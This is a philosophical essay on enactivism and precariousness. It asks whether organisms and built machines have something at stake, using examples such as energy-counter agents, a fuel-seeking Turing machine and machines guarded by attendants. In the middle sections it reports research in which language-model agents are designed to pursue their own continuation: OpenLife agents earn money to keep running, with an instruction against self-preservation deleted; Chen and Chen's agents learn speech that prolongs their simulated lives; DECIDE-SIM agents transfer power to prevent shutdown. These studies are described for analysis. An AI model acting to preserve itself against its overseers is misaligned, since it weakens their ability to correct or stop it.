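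An enactivist can partly answer this by saying that play may train skills the otter will need later and that growth builds up reserves, so both could support its survival indirectly. Barrett acknowledges that the account becomes richer if one organism contains several autonomous individuals, each with its own identity to preserve. But these additions still treat everything good as a means of persisting, and some behaviour directly conflicts with that. Pacific salmon, for example, swim upstream to spawn and die soon afterwards. Either spawning is bad for the salmon, or what is good for it includes more than its own survival.

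Barrett's objection casts doubt on the broader claim that all value, including the human enjoyment of music, comes from the need to persist. Precariousness could still give an organism something at stake, because starvation could be bad for a bacterium even if nothing were positively good for it beyond having what it needs.

### What adaptivity adds

Enactivists usually reply to the problem of the flame with adaptivity, the capacity to register that one is nearing the limits of survival and to act on it. A candle flame under a jar only shrinks and goes out as it uses up the oxygen, whereas a bacterium changes the way it swims when sugar runs short.

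The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem distinguished between establishing a norm and following one. As Barandiaran and Egbert use the distinction, an organism's metabolism establishes a norm by fixing the conditions in which the organism can survive, and its behaviour follows the norm when it moves the organism towards those conditions. Dependence belongs to establishing a norm, and adaptivity to following one. The flame arguably establishes a norm, because it needs oxygen to survive, but it does nothing that counts as following that norm.

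Adaptivity also makes the standard a matter of degree. Self-production alone is an all-or-nothing standard, since a system either produces itself or has ceased to exist, so a system cannot fail a little and recover. Di Paolo noticed this problem in the theory of autopoiesis. With adaptivity added, an organism can do badly while still alive and then do better.

Adaptivity supplies part of the direction that Villalobos and Ward could not find in a closed loop. An adaptive system reacts one way when it is approaching its limit and another when it is moving away, so it treats the two directions differently regardless of what an observer is looking at. Villalobos and Ward deliberately leave adaptivity out of their discussion and allow that the enactive attitude might be justified on other grounds, so their criticism does not rule out this reply.

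An organism can be adaptive even if it is never near its limits and so never has to turn away from them, because a capacity can exist without being used. A bacterium in a well-stocked flask would still change its swimming if the sugar fell, even if the sugar never does fall. Good regulation is also one of the main reasons some organisms are safe. If having something at stake required real risk, an organism would have less to lose the better it looked after itself, which would be perverse.

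Adaptivity only partly answers the question. Barrett argues that it leaves the norms proscriptive, since an adaptive system aims only to get back to a viable state. A critic can still ask why moving away from its limits should be good for the system and not merely what it does. If the durable bacterium swims away from heat, for example, it is adaptive in one respect without having to maintain itself. Whether heat is bad for it depends on whether avoidance is enough to give a system something at stake, or whether the system must also depend on its own activity.

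The most defensible enactive view is probably that having something at stake requires an organism that has to keep itself going and that responds to how well it is doing so. Dependence makes the limits the organism's own, and adaptivity makes those limits affect what it does. This view excludes the stone, the icicle and the flame, and includes the safe cat and the well-fed bacterium. It is still a proposal about where to draw the line. Nobody has derived from the biology the third premise of the argument from dependence, that whatever supports a self-maintaining activity is good for the system.

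### Having something at stake and feeling it

The word "concern" makes it easy to confuse having something at stake with having feelings. Weber and Varela describe an organism as "an autonomous center of concern" that can provide "an interior perspective". Saying that something concerns an organism may mean only that it affects how well the organism does, or it may mean that the organism feels concern about it, as a parent does about a sick child. The argument from dependence supports at most the first meaning, which does not involve feeling.

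A being can have something at stake while feeling nothing. A patient under a general anaesthetic feels nothing, but it is still extremely important for the patient that the oxygen keeps flowing. One could object that the patient has stakes only because feelings will return on waking. That objection doesn't apply to a tree in a drought, which plausibly needs water whether or not it has ever felt anything. But a philosopher who thinks that only conscious beings can be benefited or harmed will say that water is necessary for the tree's survival and yet does the tree no good.

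That philosopher rejects the third premise for a reason unrelated to how precarious the tree is. If she is right, stakes depend on consciousness, so an unconscious system has nothing to lose, however dependent, adaptive or at risk it is. If the enactivists are right, stakes can exist without consciousness and may have existed for billions of years before anything felt them. Feeling would still need a further explanation, because a bacterium that turns back towards sugar may be doing what is good for it without feeling anything.

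## Can a built machine depend on its own activity?

Researchers who want a simulated agent to have something to lose often give it a store of energy. The program keeps a number for each agent, lowers it at every step, raises it when the agent finds food, and removes the agent when the number reaches zero. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (Chen and Chen, 2026) describes several such systems. In one of them, DECIDE-SIM, four language-model agents each have a supply of power that shrinks every turn. An agent shuts down permanently when its power reaches zero, but the others can prevent this by transferring power to it.

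### A number that ends the agent

Suppose such an agent starts with 100 units of energy, loses 1 per step and gains 10 from each piece of food. With plenty of food nearby, it will almost certainly survive 200 steps, so its risk of ending over that period (R) is close to 0. If someone stops it from eating, the program removes it after 100 steps, so its dependence on eating (D) is close to 1. On these measures it resembles a thriving bacterium. The ending is also real in one respect, because the program computes no further actions for an agent it has removed.

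But this dependence rests on a single line of code, which removes agents when their energy reaches zero. If a programmer deletes that line, an agent's energy can fall below zero and the agent walks around as before. The energy does not power the agent's sensors, memory or rule for choosing actions, which work as well with 1 unit as with 100. The limit is therefore extrinsic. A biologist could not delete the corresponding limit in a bacterium, because the bacterium's own chemistry stops without sugar.

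A programmer can make more of the agent depend on its energy by slowing it and dulling its senses as its energy falls, until at zero it cannot move. The program would then need no separate rule for removing the agent. Other designs have less of this dependence than the simple counter. Chen and Chen mention Reachy, a simulated robot whose levels of hunger, thirst and curiosity affect how it behaves, but which stays fully capable when those levels run out. They count Reachy as only partly precarious.

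In all these cases the processor runs on mains electricity and would keep running whether the agent ate or starved. The same is true of a computer running the Game of Life, so the power supply does not distinguish an energy-counter agent from a glider. The difference is inside the simulated worlds, where a glider is gone once its squares stop renewing one another, without a further rule to end it.

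### What a decay function leaves out

Di Paolo and Thompson accept that a modeller can partly represent precariousness, for instance with a decay function, which makes chosen quantities shrink unless something replenishes them. But they argue that such a function cannot capture it fully, because in a really autonomous system whatever caused the decay would itself be precarious.

A model of a cell might represent the membrane's strength as a number that falls by 5 per cent at each step and rises when the modelled metabolism supplies repairs. If the metabolism stops, the membrane weakens, as a real one would. But the rule that subtracts the 5 per cent, the memory that holds the number and the loop that applies the rule all persist without the metabolism. In a real cell, the enzymes and ribosomes that the repairs depend on wear out too. The modeller could make the rate of repair decay as well,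 and then the rate of whatever restores it, but each addition brings another rule that the modelled cell does not have to maintain.

Di Paolo and Thompson think such models can still be useful, just as a model of a river's flow can be useful without being a river. But they conclude that traditional computational models cannot reproduce full autonomy. They suggest that a complete model may have to be a material system whose own processes are precarious and operationally closed, which is not how computers typically work.

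Cells also depend on things they do not maintain, such as their carbon atoms, so Di Paolo and Thompson's claim is more plausible if it is about the parts that do the maintaining. A cell has to rebuild the parts that do its rebuilding, whereas a program on an ordinary computer does nothing to preserve the circuits that run it. This does not show that every possible computer must be like that.

In the most common kind of computer main memory, each bit is a small electric charge that leaks away, so a circuit has to read and rewrite it many times a second. If the circuit stops, the contents soon disappear. A program stored there therefore depends on the machine's activity. But the circuit doesn't depend on the program, because it draws its power from the wall and runs whatever the memory holds. For the dependence to be mutual, the program would have to do something that kept the circuit running.

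### A Turing machine that looks for fuel

Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, propose a machine of roughly this kind. They start with an ordinary Turing machine, the simple device Alan Turing used to define computation. It reads a symbol on a tape, and fixed rules determine what it writes, which way it moves and what state it enters next. Villalobos and Dewhurst argue that a physical Turing machine already meets two enactive criteria for autonomy, closure and self-determination.

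They argue for closure by treating the tape as the machine's environment. What the machine writes affects what it later reads, so the machine and the tape form a loop. They compare this to a thermostat whose sensor and radiator are in the same house. If the radiator were in a different house, its heat would never reach the sensor, and there would be no loop. A Turing machine that read from one tape and wrote on another would likewise be open. They add that the machine is self-determining because its own structure determines how it responds to each symbol.

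Neither result requires much of a machine. Villalobos and Dewhurst report that Maturana regarded every physical system as self-determining in this sense and used push-button machines as his examples. The loop through the tape is a loop of influence, and Di Paolo and Thompson's definition requires more than influence. Changing a symbol on the tape will usually make the machine do something different instead of stopping, so the change has a contextual effect but doesn't remove an enabling condition.

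Villalobos and Dewhurst recognise that precariousness requires enabling relations, so they imagine a different machine. Engineers normally keep a computer's power supply independent of its computations, so a computer that gets every sum wrong still has electricity. But we could build a mobile Turing machine that ran on chemical fuel and computed how to find more of it. Its computations and its fuel supply would then enable each other. Villalobos and Dewhurst say this machine would have "at least some degree" of precarious autonomy, or something close to it.

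Their proposal meets the dependence sense of precariousness but does not involve the risk sense. They do not say that fuel is scarce or that the machine is likely to fail. In a warehouse full of fuel, the machine's R could be close to zero. But if its search program froze, it would run out of fuel and be unable to restart by itself, so its D would be close to 1 over any period longer than a tank lasts. It would stop because it had no energy, whereas the agent with an energy counter stops because of a line of code.

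Outside support could remove this dependence. If the machine also had a solar panel that kept its processor and motor running whenever the search for fuel failed, its computations would continue without the loop and would no longer be precarious by Di Paolo and Thompson's test.

The fuel-seeking machine also improves on Nave's swingball robot, whose game did nothing to secure the electricity it needed. But it does not meet her other demand, that the activity rebuild the structure that makes it possible. When the fuel runs out, the head, the tape and the motor stay intact, and a passer-by with a can of fuel could start the machine again. A cell that goes without energy for long enough breaks down, and more sugar would not revive it. Villalobos and Dewhurst claim only to have shown that a precarious computer is conceivable, and they leave aside whether it would have norms or purposes of its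 own.

### Sustaining a habit instead of a body

Building a machine that produces its own body has proved difficult, according to *The Problem of Meaning* (2022), an article about artificial agency. The article describes an alternative that Di Paolo first proposed, which is to build robots whose patterns of sensing and moving sustain themselves, as human habits do.

For example, a delivery robot might strengthen the connections behind a route each time it takes it, while unused connections weaken. The habit would last only as long as the robot kept taking the route. It would therefore have a high D, and a low R if the robot made the trip every day. But the robot itself would survive the loss of the habit. Whether this is enough depends on whether we want to call the robot precarious or its way of behaving.

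In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) leave this question open. They ask whether self-maintenance in an artificial agent should mean looking after its battery, its hardware or what it has learned. The fuel-seeking machine maintains its energy supply, and the delivery robot maintains a learned skill, but neither repairs its hardware.

### Agents that have to pay for themselves

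Money can take the place of fuel. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six language-model agents that have to pay their own running costs. A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so the software around it stores the agent's memories, loads a description of who the agent is and wakes it at regular intervals. Every call to the model reduces the agent's budget, and the researchers count an agent as dead when its budget runs out. The agents can use the internet, publish their work and receive payments. The researchers followed them for about twelve weeks, until mid-June 2026.

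The agents did respond to the shortage of money. They saved, waited and changed strategy when mass posting brought little response and platforms blocked their attempts to earn. One agent, sami, compiled its essays into a short book, and on day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5, the first income any of the agents had earned outside a task set by the researchers.

The agents began with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to sustain itself before the money ran out. From 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day, so the income from the book equals eight hours of the allowance. Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents and their surroundings. Websites require phone numbers and tests that assume a human user, which leaves agents few ways to earn. The agents were also much worse at finding problems whose solution would keep them going than at solving problems they were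 given.

A bacterium runs down when its metabolism stops, but an OpenLife agent spends money only when it runs, so an agent that did nothing would have lasted longer. At first the software woke the agent every five minutes. Dozens of wake-ups a night, at a few cents each, used up most of the daily budget even though the agent only went back to sleep. If someone had blocked all its calls, its balance would not have changed, and it could have resumed once the block was lifted.

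D can therefore be negative. Over a period in which an active agent spends its whole balance and an idle one spends nothing, the chance of survival is 0 with the activity and 1 without it, so D is −1. Blocking only the agents' attempts to earn would have made little difference before 9 May, because they would have run out of money either way. Over several weeks, R was therefore close to 1 and D for earning was close to zero. The allowance then lowered R but did not change D for earning. Masumori and colleagues set out to build agents that had to earn their continued existence, but so far the agents have been at risk without depending on their own earnings. An agent that regularly earned more than it spent would depend on them.

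The researchers decided that an empty budget counts as death, and they can also halt any agent. But five of the six agents have real bills, because they run on commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These companies normally charge for use, so the agents' calls would presumably fail if nobody paid. The sixth runs on a local model, where the budget may be closer to an ordinary energy counter. Either way, the agent's memory files would still exist after the money ran out, and someone could pay to restart it.

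OpenLife gives only weak evidence that the threat of running out made the agents more active. Masumori and colleagues counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, and the share of such messages rose steeply after late April. But at that time the researchers had also deleted a standing instruction not to pursue self-preservation and begun telling the agents that they were artificial life. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of these changes from behaviour that emerged by itself. They also say that OpenLife is not a controlled experiment, and they do not claim that its agents are operationally closed or autopoietic.

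### A simulated body that wears out

Chen and Chen ran a more controlled test to find out what it would take for an artificial agent's use of language to matter to its own continued existence. Precariousness is one of their three requirements. They call an artificial system precarious if it regulates the conditions it needs to continue existing, these conditions can deteriorate or fail, its actions partly determine how they change, and those changes affect its later behaviour.

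This definition is closer to the dependence sense than to the risk sense, because it does not require any particular likelihood of failure. It also includes something like adaptivity. But it is weaker than Di Paolo and Thompson's condition, because a system could meet it even if its actions only sped up its decline. For example, an OpenLife agent would last longest if it never woke, but one that saves money by sleeping longer arguably still meets the definition.

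Chen and Chen's agent has a simulated body with 350 points of health, which can only fall. In each round, a scripted partner makes a request. The agent can stay silent, ask for protection without answering, or answer and ask for protection. If it does both, it either appeals to its vulnerability or offers the answer in exchange. A fixed template turns its choice into words. If the partner agrees to protect it, the agent avoids that round's wear from the environment, though speaking and answering still reduce its health. The agent's life ends permanently when its health reaches zero.

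Each event does more damage as the body wears out. Without random variation, an event with base damage b removes b(2 − h/350) points from a body with health h. The factor in brackets rises from 1 at full health to 2 at death, and each event multiplies it by 1 + b/350. A silent agent suffers four events per round with b = 1, so it dies after ln 2 / ln(1 + 1/350) ≈ 243 events, or about 61 rounds. The same calculation gives the other lifetimes, with base damage of 0.25 for asking without answering and 1.75 for answering.

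| What the agent does every round | If partners always protect it | If partners never protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | not possible | about 61 rounds |
| Asks for protection without answering | about 970 rounds | about 57 rounds |
| Answers and asks for protection | about 139 rounds | about 42 rounds |

Speaking can therefore prolong or shorten the agent's life, depending on how partners respond. Answering causes 1.75 points of base damage and protection prevents 4, so answering beats silence only if it brings protection more than about 44 per cent of the time. The agent has to learn how likely protection is. In one version of its world, partners tend to protect it if it answers polite requests with an appeal and businesslike requests with an offer of exchange. In another version, the reverse tends to bring protection. Over 60 rounds, agents in the two worlds learned opposite habits.

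Chen and Chen then ran the trained agents until they died. Agents that used everything they had learned lasted about 1.4 rounds longer than agents that ignored differences between partners and styles of request. That gain was about 5 per cent, which implies that the agents lived for a further 28 rounds or so, roughly 88 in all. A second set of agents gave a similar result.

The agent depends on what it does, since it normally lasts about 88 rounds but only 61 if it is silent. Like a starving bacterium, it must keep acting just to slow its decline. Over 70 rounds, a silent agent has practically no chance of surviving and a normal one probably has a good chance, so D is high and R is fairly low. Over 150 rounds, nearly all the agents would probably die, so R is close to 1 and D is close to zero. The 60 rounds of training would show almost nothing, because even a silent agent would usually survive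 them.

To find out what mortality adds, Chen and Chen compared three versions of the same trained agents. In one, damage accumulated until death. In another, the program restored the agent's health after every round, and in the last, health never changed. They started from 200 agents and repeated the comparison with 200 others. In every version, the kind of answer that suited the partner was about 30 percentage points more likely to bring protection than the kind that did not. But only the mortal agents gained lasting health from this. Over the next 40 rounds, mortal agents that used everything they had learned survived longer than those that ignored the differences, by about 1.3 rounds in the first set and 1.0 in the second.

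Part of this result follows from the design. If a program restores an agent's health after each round, the agent cannot carry better health into the next one. Chen and Chen also gave the agents different goals. The mortal agents tried to maximise their expected remaining life, while those in the other two versions sought a high score for obtaining protection cheaply, so it is unsurprising that health affected only the mortal agents' choices. The effect was also small. Changing an agent's health from fairly good to very poor shifted probability from some actions to others, but this shift was less than 2 percentage points larger in the mortal version than in either of the others.

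The experiment shows that an agent can learn to speak in ways that prolong its simulated life. But Chen and Chen set the 350 points, the rate of wear and the rule for death, and the computer would run just as well if health fell to zero in the first round. They acknowledge that their agent does not produce itself and lacks both closure and limits that come from its own organisation.

### Who chose the condition?

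People chose the conditions under which all these machines end, but that alone doesn't rule out the machines depending on their own activity. A designer can make a system's end depend on what the system does, and a system can also end under conditions that nobody chose and that are unrelated to its activity.

Suppose biologists alter a bacterium so that it cannot live without a nutrient found only in their laboratory. They chose the condition, but the bacterium still has to take in the nutrient and use it to rebuild itself, so its D is as high as before. The limit is also intrinsic, because it now follows from the bacterium's chemistry. A programmer who ends every simulated agent after 1,000 steps has also chosen a condition, but nothing the agents do affects it.

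Nobody decided that wild bacteria should need food or that a robot's wiring should corrode in damp air. The bacteria's survival depends on their activity, but the wiring may corrode at the same rate whatever the robot does. Chen and Chen mention another physical case, from structural engineering, where controllers reduce vibration damage to a structure and so extend its working life. Over a period in which the structure would fail without its controller, D is positive. This dependence is modest, since the controller does not repair the metal, but it exists because metal cracks under strain, not because of a rule in a program.

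How a condition arose is therefore poor evidence about dependence, and it is better to block the activity and see what stops. The simple energy counter is unconvincing because almost nothing stops except what a rule in the program stops, and this would be equally true if the rule had arisen by accident.

### Where a machine's standards come from

The designer matters more when we ask whose standard a machine is meeting. Rafiee and Sutton distinguish whether an agent evaluates its own behaviour from whether the criteria it uses come from the agent itself. In their view, a system trained on examples labelled by people does neither, because people supply both the verdicts and the standard. A controller that steers towards a target can register whether it is getting closer, but an engineer chose the target. In reinforcement learning, the agent can judge a whole course of action by its later effects,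 but the designer still specifies the reward. Some newer methods reward an agent for learning to predict or control its surroundings, which makes its standards less rigid. Rafiee and Sutton think none of these methods achieves full autonomy, in which the standard would arise from the agent's own organisation.

Chen and Chen's agent evaluates its options by how long each would let it live. Chen and Chen wrote this rule separately from the rule for what kills the agent. They could have told it to aim for the shortest possible life, and its body would have worn out by the same equation. Dependence on its own activity therefore does not guarantee that a machine aims to keep itself going. An engineer has to connect the two or build a machine in which they cannot be separated.

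Some critics doubt that evaluation gives even organisms a perspective of their own. In *Strange (mental) machines*, Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands ask how a simple organism could judge whether its state is good or bad for it. If the judgement is a further change in the organism's structure, something would have to judge that change too, and so on without end. If a blind mechanism can make the judgement, they ask whether we would still call it a mind. Chen and Chen's agent shows that regulation can work without this regress, because the agent just compares a few estimates and picks the highest, but it doesn't settle whether such a mechanism would count as a mind.

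In *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, Froese and Taguchi (2019) think the difficulty goes deeper than the design of any particular machine. They agree with enactivists that things are meaningful to living beings because those beings' existence is precarious, and they doubt that deep neural networks or cognitive robotics address the problem of meaning. They also argue that science needs a non-deterministic concept of nature that leaves room for subjective influences. Presumably, they worry that if the physical state of a robot and its surroundings always fixed what happened next, whether anything mattered to the robot would make no difference to its behaviour. In a note, they describe this revision as a small conceptual step for a science already used to unpredictable phenomena, though one with profound implications.

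Indeterminism is clearly not enough. In a public report on *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, a referee agreed with Froese and Taguchi that it is necessary but insufficient. An engineer could easily connect the fuel-seeking machine to a detector of radioactive decay, so that chance influenced its movements, but it is hard to see how this would make fuel matter to the machine. It is much less certain whether indeterminism is necessary. If it is, a deterministic machine that rebuilt all its own parts would still lack meaning. But a bacterium with deterministic chemistry would lack it too, so the argument is not really about the difference between machines and organisms.

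## Does building a machine to last, or guarding it, remove its precariousness?

Villalobos and Dewhurst's imagined machine runs on chemical fuel and computes where to find more. Suppose its owner wants it never to stop. She could improve its search until it almost never ran out of fuel, rebuild it so that it needed hardly any upkeep, or hire an attendant to fill the tank whenever the search failed. All three would make the machine last, but they would affect its precariousness differently.

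### Reliable upkeep and durable parts

We can compare them by their risk of ending (R) and by how far their chance of survival drops when someone blocks their own activity (D). We assume a period of one day and a tank so small that a machine finding no fuel will be empty by evening and unable to restart itself. All the figures are illustrative.

With a very good search program, the machine might have a 0.9999 chance of surviving the day. Without the search it would certainly run out, so its chance would be 0. This gives R = 0.0001 and D = 0.9999. The engineers have made the search more reliable, but the machine needs it as much as before.

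A durable machine might instead have a power source that lasts for decades and parts that barely wear. It does no upkeep except wiping dust off its cooling vents, which helps a little. If its chance of surviving the day is 0.9999 with this activity and 0.9998 without it, R is again 0.0001, but D is only 0.0001. Counting how often the two machines stopped would not distinguish them.

Wiping the vents makes more of a difference over a longer period. If the daily figures stay the same, about half of a large group of durable machines would still be running after 19 years, but only a quarter would be if someone prevented them from wiping their vents. D over 19 years is therefore about 0.25. So a machine with durable parts can do without upkeep for a day but may still need it over many years.

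### Adding a keeper

Suppose the owner keeps the original machine and hires an attendant, who watches the fuel gauge and refills the tank before the engine falters. Let h be the chance that the machine's own search fails on a given day, and q the chance that the attendant succeeds when needed. We assume that the machine would certainly stop if it had neither its own activity nor the attendant, and that the attendant is equally reliable every day.

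If nobody interferes, the machine stops only when its search and the attendant both fail, so

R = h(1 − q).

If someone blocks the search, the machine survives only when the attendant succeeds, which has probability q. The drop in its chance of survival is therefore

D = [1 − h(1 − q)] − q = (1 − h)(1 − q).

Suppose the search fails on 1 day in 100 and the attendant fails 1 time in 1,000, so h = 0.01 and q = 0.999.

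| | R | D |
|---|---|---|
| **Search that hardly ever fails** | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| **Durable parts** | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| **Ordinary search, no attendant** | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| **Ordinary search, with an attendant** | 0.00001 | 0.00099 |

The attendant divides both the risk and the dependence by 1,000. If engineers had instead reduced R to 0.00001 by improving the search, D would have risen slightly, to 0.99999. The share of the machine's survival that is due to its own activity, D/P, also falls with the attendant, from 100 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, so the fall in D is not just a result of measuring dependence by subtraction.

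People also call a machine guarded when someone only keeps danger away from it, for instance by locking the fuel depot against thieves. Like a better search, this kind of guarding lowers h but leaves D unchanged. D falls only if the keeper could take over the machine's upkeep.

R and D fall by the same factor only if the attendant is as reliable on days when the machine's search fails as on days when it works. Suppose the search fails only when there is a flood, and the attendant can get through the water only half the time. R is then 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the attendant only halves the risk. But D is still 0.00099, because on dry days the attendant could nearly always have replaced the search. An attendant can therefore make a machine's own activity almost unnecessary and still leave it in considerable danger.

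### Is the dependence gone or only hidden?

It seems odd that D can fall so far when nobody has touched the machine. Philosophers have discussed a similar puzzle about dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in certain ways under certain conditions, such as a fragile glass's tendency to break when struck. In *How To Speak of the Colors*, Mark Johnston describes a fragile cup with a support packed inside it. When an ordinary cup shatters, a few bonds break, the cup deforms, and then many more bonds break. The support prevents the deformation, so the packed cup would survive a blow, but Johnston thinks it is still fragile. The packing only masks its fragility, because it comes from outside the cup and leaves the cup itself unchanged.

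In *Finkish Dispositions*, the philosopher David Lewis mentions glass-blowers who anneal a new joint, which makes the joint itself less fragile. Using durable parts is like annealing, because it changes what the machine needs. An attendant is more like packing, which protects glass but leaves it fragile. On this view, the machine still tends to stop when its search stops, but the attendant keeps that from happening.

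Something can mask a disposition without ever coming into use. *On Dispositional Masks* gives the example of a glass in bubble wrap that nobody ever drops. The wrap still masks the glass's fragility. Likewise, an attendant could mask the machine's dependence even if the search never failed and the attendant never had to supply fuel.

One could object that the packed cup is no longer disposed to break when struck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Choi and Gundersen take this view. They think the cup has a more complicated disposition, to break when struck without packing. On the same view, the guarded machine no longer depends on its search, although it would if the attendant left.

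Alexander Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, gives a reason against such rewording. Arsenic is still poisonous to someone who has taken dimercaprol, an antidote to it. Suppose we redefined a poison as something that kills people who have taken no antidote to any poison. If a cobra bit someone who had taken dimercaprol, the venom would kill her, but we could not explain her death using the new definition, because she had taken an antidote, though the wrong one.

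Backups for machines raise the same problem. Suppose the attendant can refill the tank but cannot repair the pump that cools the engine. If the pump fails and the machine stops, we say it stopped because it depended on its pump. We could not give this explanation if "depends" meant "would stop if it had no backup of any kind", because the machine did have a backup. We could instead specify a separate backup for each kind of failure, but then we would already need to know what the machine depended on.

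Bird's argument does not show that every disposition is like fragility. The encyclopedia also discusses Sydney Shoemaker's example of a key that can open his front door. If a locksmith replaces the lock, the key can no longer open the door, even though the key has not changed. Jennifer McKitrick argues that many dispositions, such as vulnerability, depend on a thing's surroundings in this way, though Park disputes her examples. The attendant hides the machine's dependence on its own activity if that dependence is like fragility, but removes it if the dependence is like the key's ability to open the door.

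### A keeper inside the machine

Engineers often build the backup into the machine, for example as a second search program that starts when the first one fails. Such a backup is harder to describe as a mask, because Johnston's masks come from outside the thing they protect. Handfield and Bird (2007) argue in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* that people cannot have a simple disposition to follow a rule if other permanent, internal dispositions interfere with it. Similarly, a permanent second search program changes what the machine is disposed to do.

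The machine still depends on its own activity. If the second program is as reliable as the attendant was, blocking only the first gives D = 0.00099. But both programs now belong to the machine, so to remove its search activity we have to block both. The machine then certainly stops, and D is 0.99999. Similarly, a cell with two chemical pathways for making the same material can survive losing either pathway but not both.

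As with the patient and the ventilator, the value of D depends on where we draw the system's boundary. An attendant with a fuel can is clearly outside the machine, but there may be no clear answer for a backup computer in the same building.

### Who did the work

A low D can also be misleading for another reason. Suppose one gardener waters a plant every morning, and another checks it at noon and would water it if the soil were dry. The first gardener's watering keeps the plant alive, although the plant would have survived without it. In *Causation*, Lewis calls a backup like the second gardener a preempted potential cause, meaning one that did not produce the effect but would have if the actual cause had been absent.

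Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, calls such cases the most notorious difficulty for the simplest theory of causes, on which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. D relies on the same comparison, so it has the same weakness. On 99 days in 100, the machine finds its own fuel and the attendant does nothing. The machine's own activity keeps it running on those days, but D is almost zero because the attendant would have helped if it had found none.

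A different attendant might fill the tank every morning without waiting for the search to fail, so that the machine searches only on the rare mornings when the attendant doesn't come. If the reliabilities are the same, R is still 0.00001 and D is still 0.00099. R and D can therefore be the same for a machine that normally sustains itself and for one that hardly ever does.

To judge whether a system keeps itself going, we have to look at what it does as well as what would happen if it stopped. A machine with an attendant on standby still maintains itself on most days. A machine that an attendant refuels every morning could maintain itself but usually does not, so its dependence on its own activity would show only if the attendant left.

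### Choosing between the two readings

Di Paolo and Thompson's definition seems to support the view that the attendant removes precariousness. The attendant would keep the machine's processor and motor running even if the machine didn't search, so by that definition these processes are no more precarious than if the machine had a solar panel.

But another part of Di Paolo and Thompson's account fits better with a hidden dependence. They say that each process in the network has a "natural tendency" to stop, which the other processes prevent. So the tendency still exists while the other processes counteract it, and it is hard to see why the same help from outside the network would remove it.

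They could reply that they are asking what makes a system an individual. If a process doesn't need the network to keep going, the network doesn't explain why the process lasts, even if it would stop when left entirely to itself. The test is reasonable for that purpose, but that doesn't mean it should also tell us whether a system has something to lose.

*On Dispositional Masks* distinguishes two uses of dispositions, to predict what will happen and to explain what did. To predict whether the machine will still be running tonight, we need to know about the attendant and can ignore the hidden dependence. But to explain why the owner has to employ an attendant, we have to mention that the machine needs fuel and would otherwise have to find it. The durable machine does not need an attendant, so there is nothing of this kind to explain.

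The question of stakes is closer to the second of these. The main objection earlier to basing stakes on risk was that a better thermostat would leave the bacteria in a flask with less at stake, although nothing about them had changed. An attendant in the next room raises the same problem for dependence if we measure it by D. When the attendant starts work, D falls from 0.99 to 0.00099, yet the machine uses the same fuel for the same purpose. If fuel was good for the machine before the attendant arrived, it is hard to see why it should not be good for it afterward.

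So someone who thinks that dependence gives a system something at stake has good reason to treat the keeper as a mask. Otherwise they would have to give up the thermostat objection, one of their best arguments against the risk view. They can still use numbers, but they should calculate D as it would be without the keeper. This gives 0.99 for the fuel-seeking machine and leaves the durable machine at 0.0001.

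They must also say which outside help to leave out of the calculation. As with the bacterium's sugar, we should keep whatever the system uses for its upkeep and remove only what would do the upkeep in its place. So we keep the fuel in the depot, because the machine's search makes use of it, and remove the attendant, who would replace the search.

### Patients and farm animals

People protect one another and their animals at least as carefully as they protect machines. If guarding a machine meant that nothing was at stake for it, we would need to explain why guarding a patient doesn't have the same effect.

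After heart surgery, doctors sometimes connect a patient to a temporary pacemaker outside the body, which can be set to send a pulse only when the heart's own beat is late. Suppose a patient's heart rhythm would fail on 1 day in 100, fatally unless the pacemaker took over, which it would do 99.9 per cent of the time. These figures match those for the machine and its attendant, so D for the heart's own rhythm is also 0.00099. Nobody would conclude from the pacemaker's reliability that the patient had almost nothing at stake.

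Someone who does take D at face value can answer that the pacemaker replaces only one of the patient's activities. As with the patient on a ventilator, D for metabolism is still high. This answer is fair, and it also works for a dairy cow in a barn. The farmer brings her hay, so her survival hardly depends on her finding grass, and the walls keep wolves out, which lowers only her risk. But her survival still depends on her body digesting the hay and repairing its cells.

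The cow is therefore a poor match for a machine with a backup for everything it does. She is more like a machine that rebuilds its own parts while an attendant brings it fuel. If precariousness gives the cow something at stake, we should say the same of this machine, provided it also resembles her in the other ways that matter, such as adaptivity. It would be inconsistent to count the attendant's help against the machine but not the farmer's help against the cow.

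Suppose doctors could guard a healthy woman as fully as the machine, by attaching a device that would take over the work of any of her cells as soon as the cell failed. Her cells never fail, so the device does nothing. D for her metabolism is now close to zero, but her body works exactly as before. It is very hard to believe that food and air stopped being good for her when the doctors switched the device on.

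A critic could say that she has something at stake only because she has feelings and plans. We can avoid this objection by putting a similar device in the soil beside a tree. If water is good for the tree at all, the idle device doesn't seem to change that. This supports the view that keepers hide dependence instead of removing it, although the argument relies on intuitions about a device that nobody can build.

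A better reason for denying stakes to most guarded machines is that they do almost nothing to keep themselves going. Technicians power and cool an ordinary server in a data centre and replace its broken parts, whatever it is computing. In the formula, h is 1, so R = 1 − q and D = 0. Without the technicians, the server would soon stop however well it worked, so D would still be 0. The technicians are therefore not hiding any dependence on the server's own activity.

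We can therefore test machines and animals in the same way, by asking what each would do for itself if its keepers stopped looking after it, and whether that would help it survive. The cow would still digest what she ate and repair her tissues, and she might find grass. The fuel-seeking machine would look for fuel, but the server would keep computing until the power ran out. If the server has nothing at stake, it is because it does not maintain itself, not because somebody looks after it.

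### What would happen to us?

Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, and so to protect people much more thoroughly than any hospital does now. In *Beyond Disintegration*, the philosopher Marilyn Stendera (2022) asks how this would affect us if enactivists are right that our precariousness makes a meaningful life possible.

Stendera points out that transhumanists do not generally expect to become unable to die. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns against ageing, speaks of "amortality" partly to make this clear. A person who no longer aged could still be killed in an accident. She therefore thinks it more accurate to speak of changing the limits of our precariousness than of escaping it, and she notes that trying to live longer could simply express the self-maintenance that enactivists find in every organism. She also raises the concern that if precariousness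 makes cognition possible, a person who eliminated it would end their own way of being.

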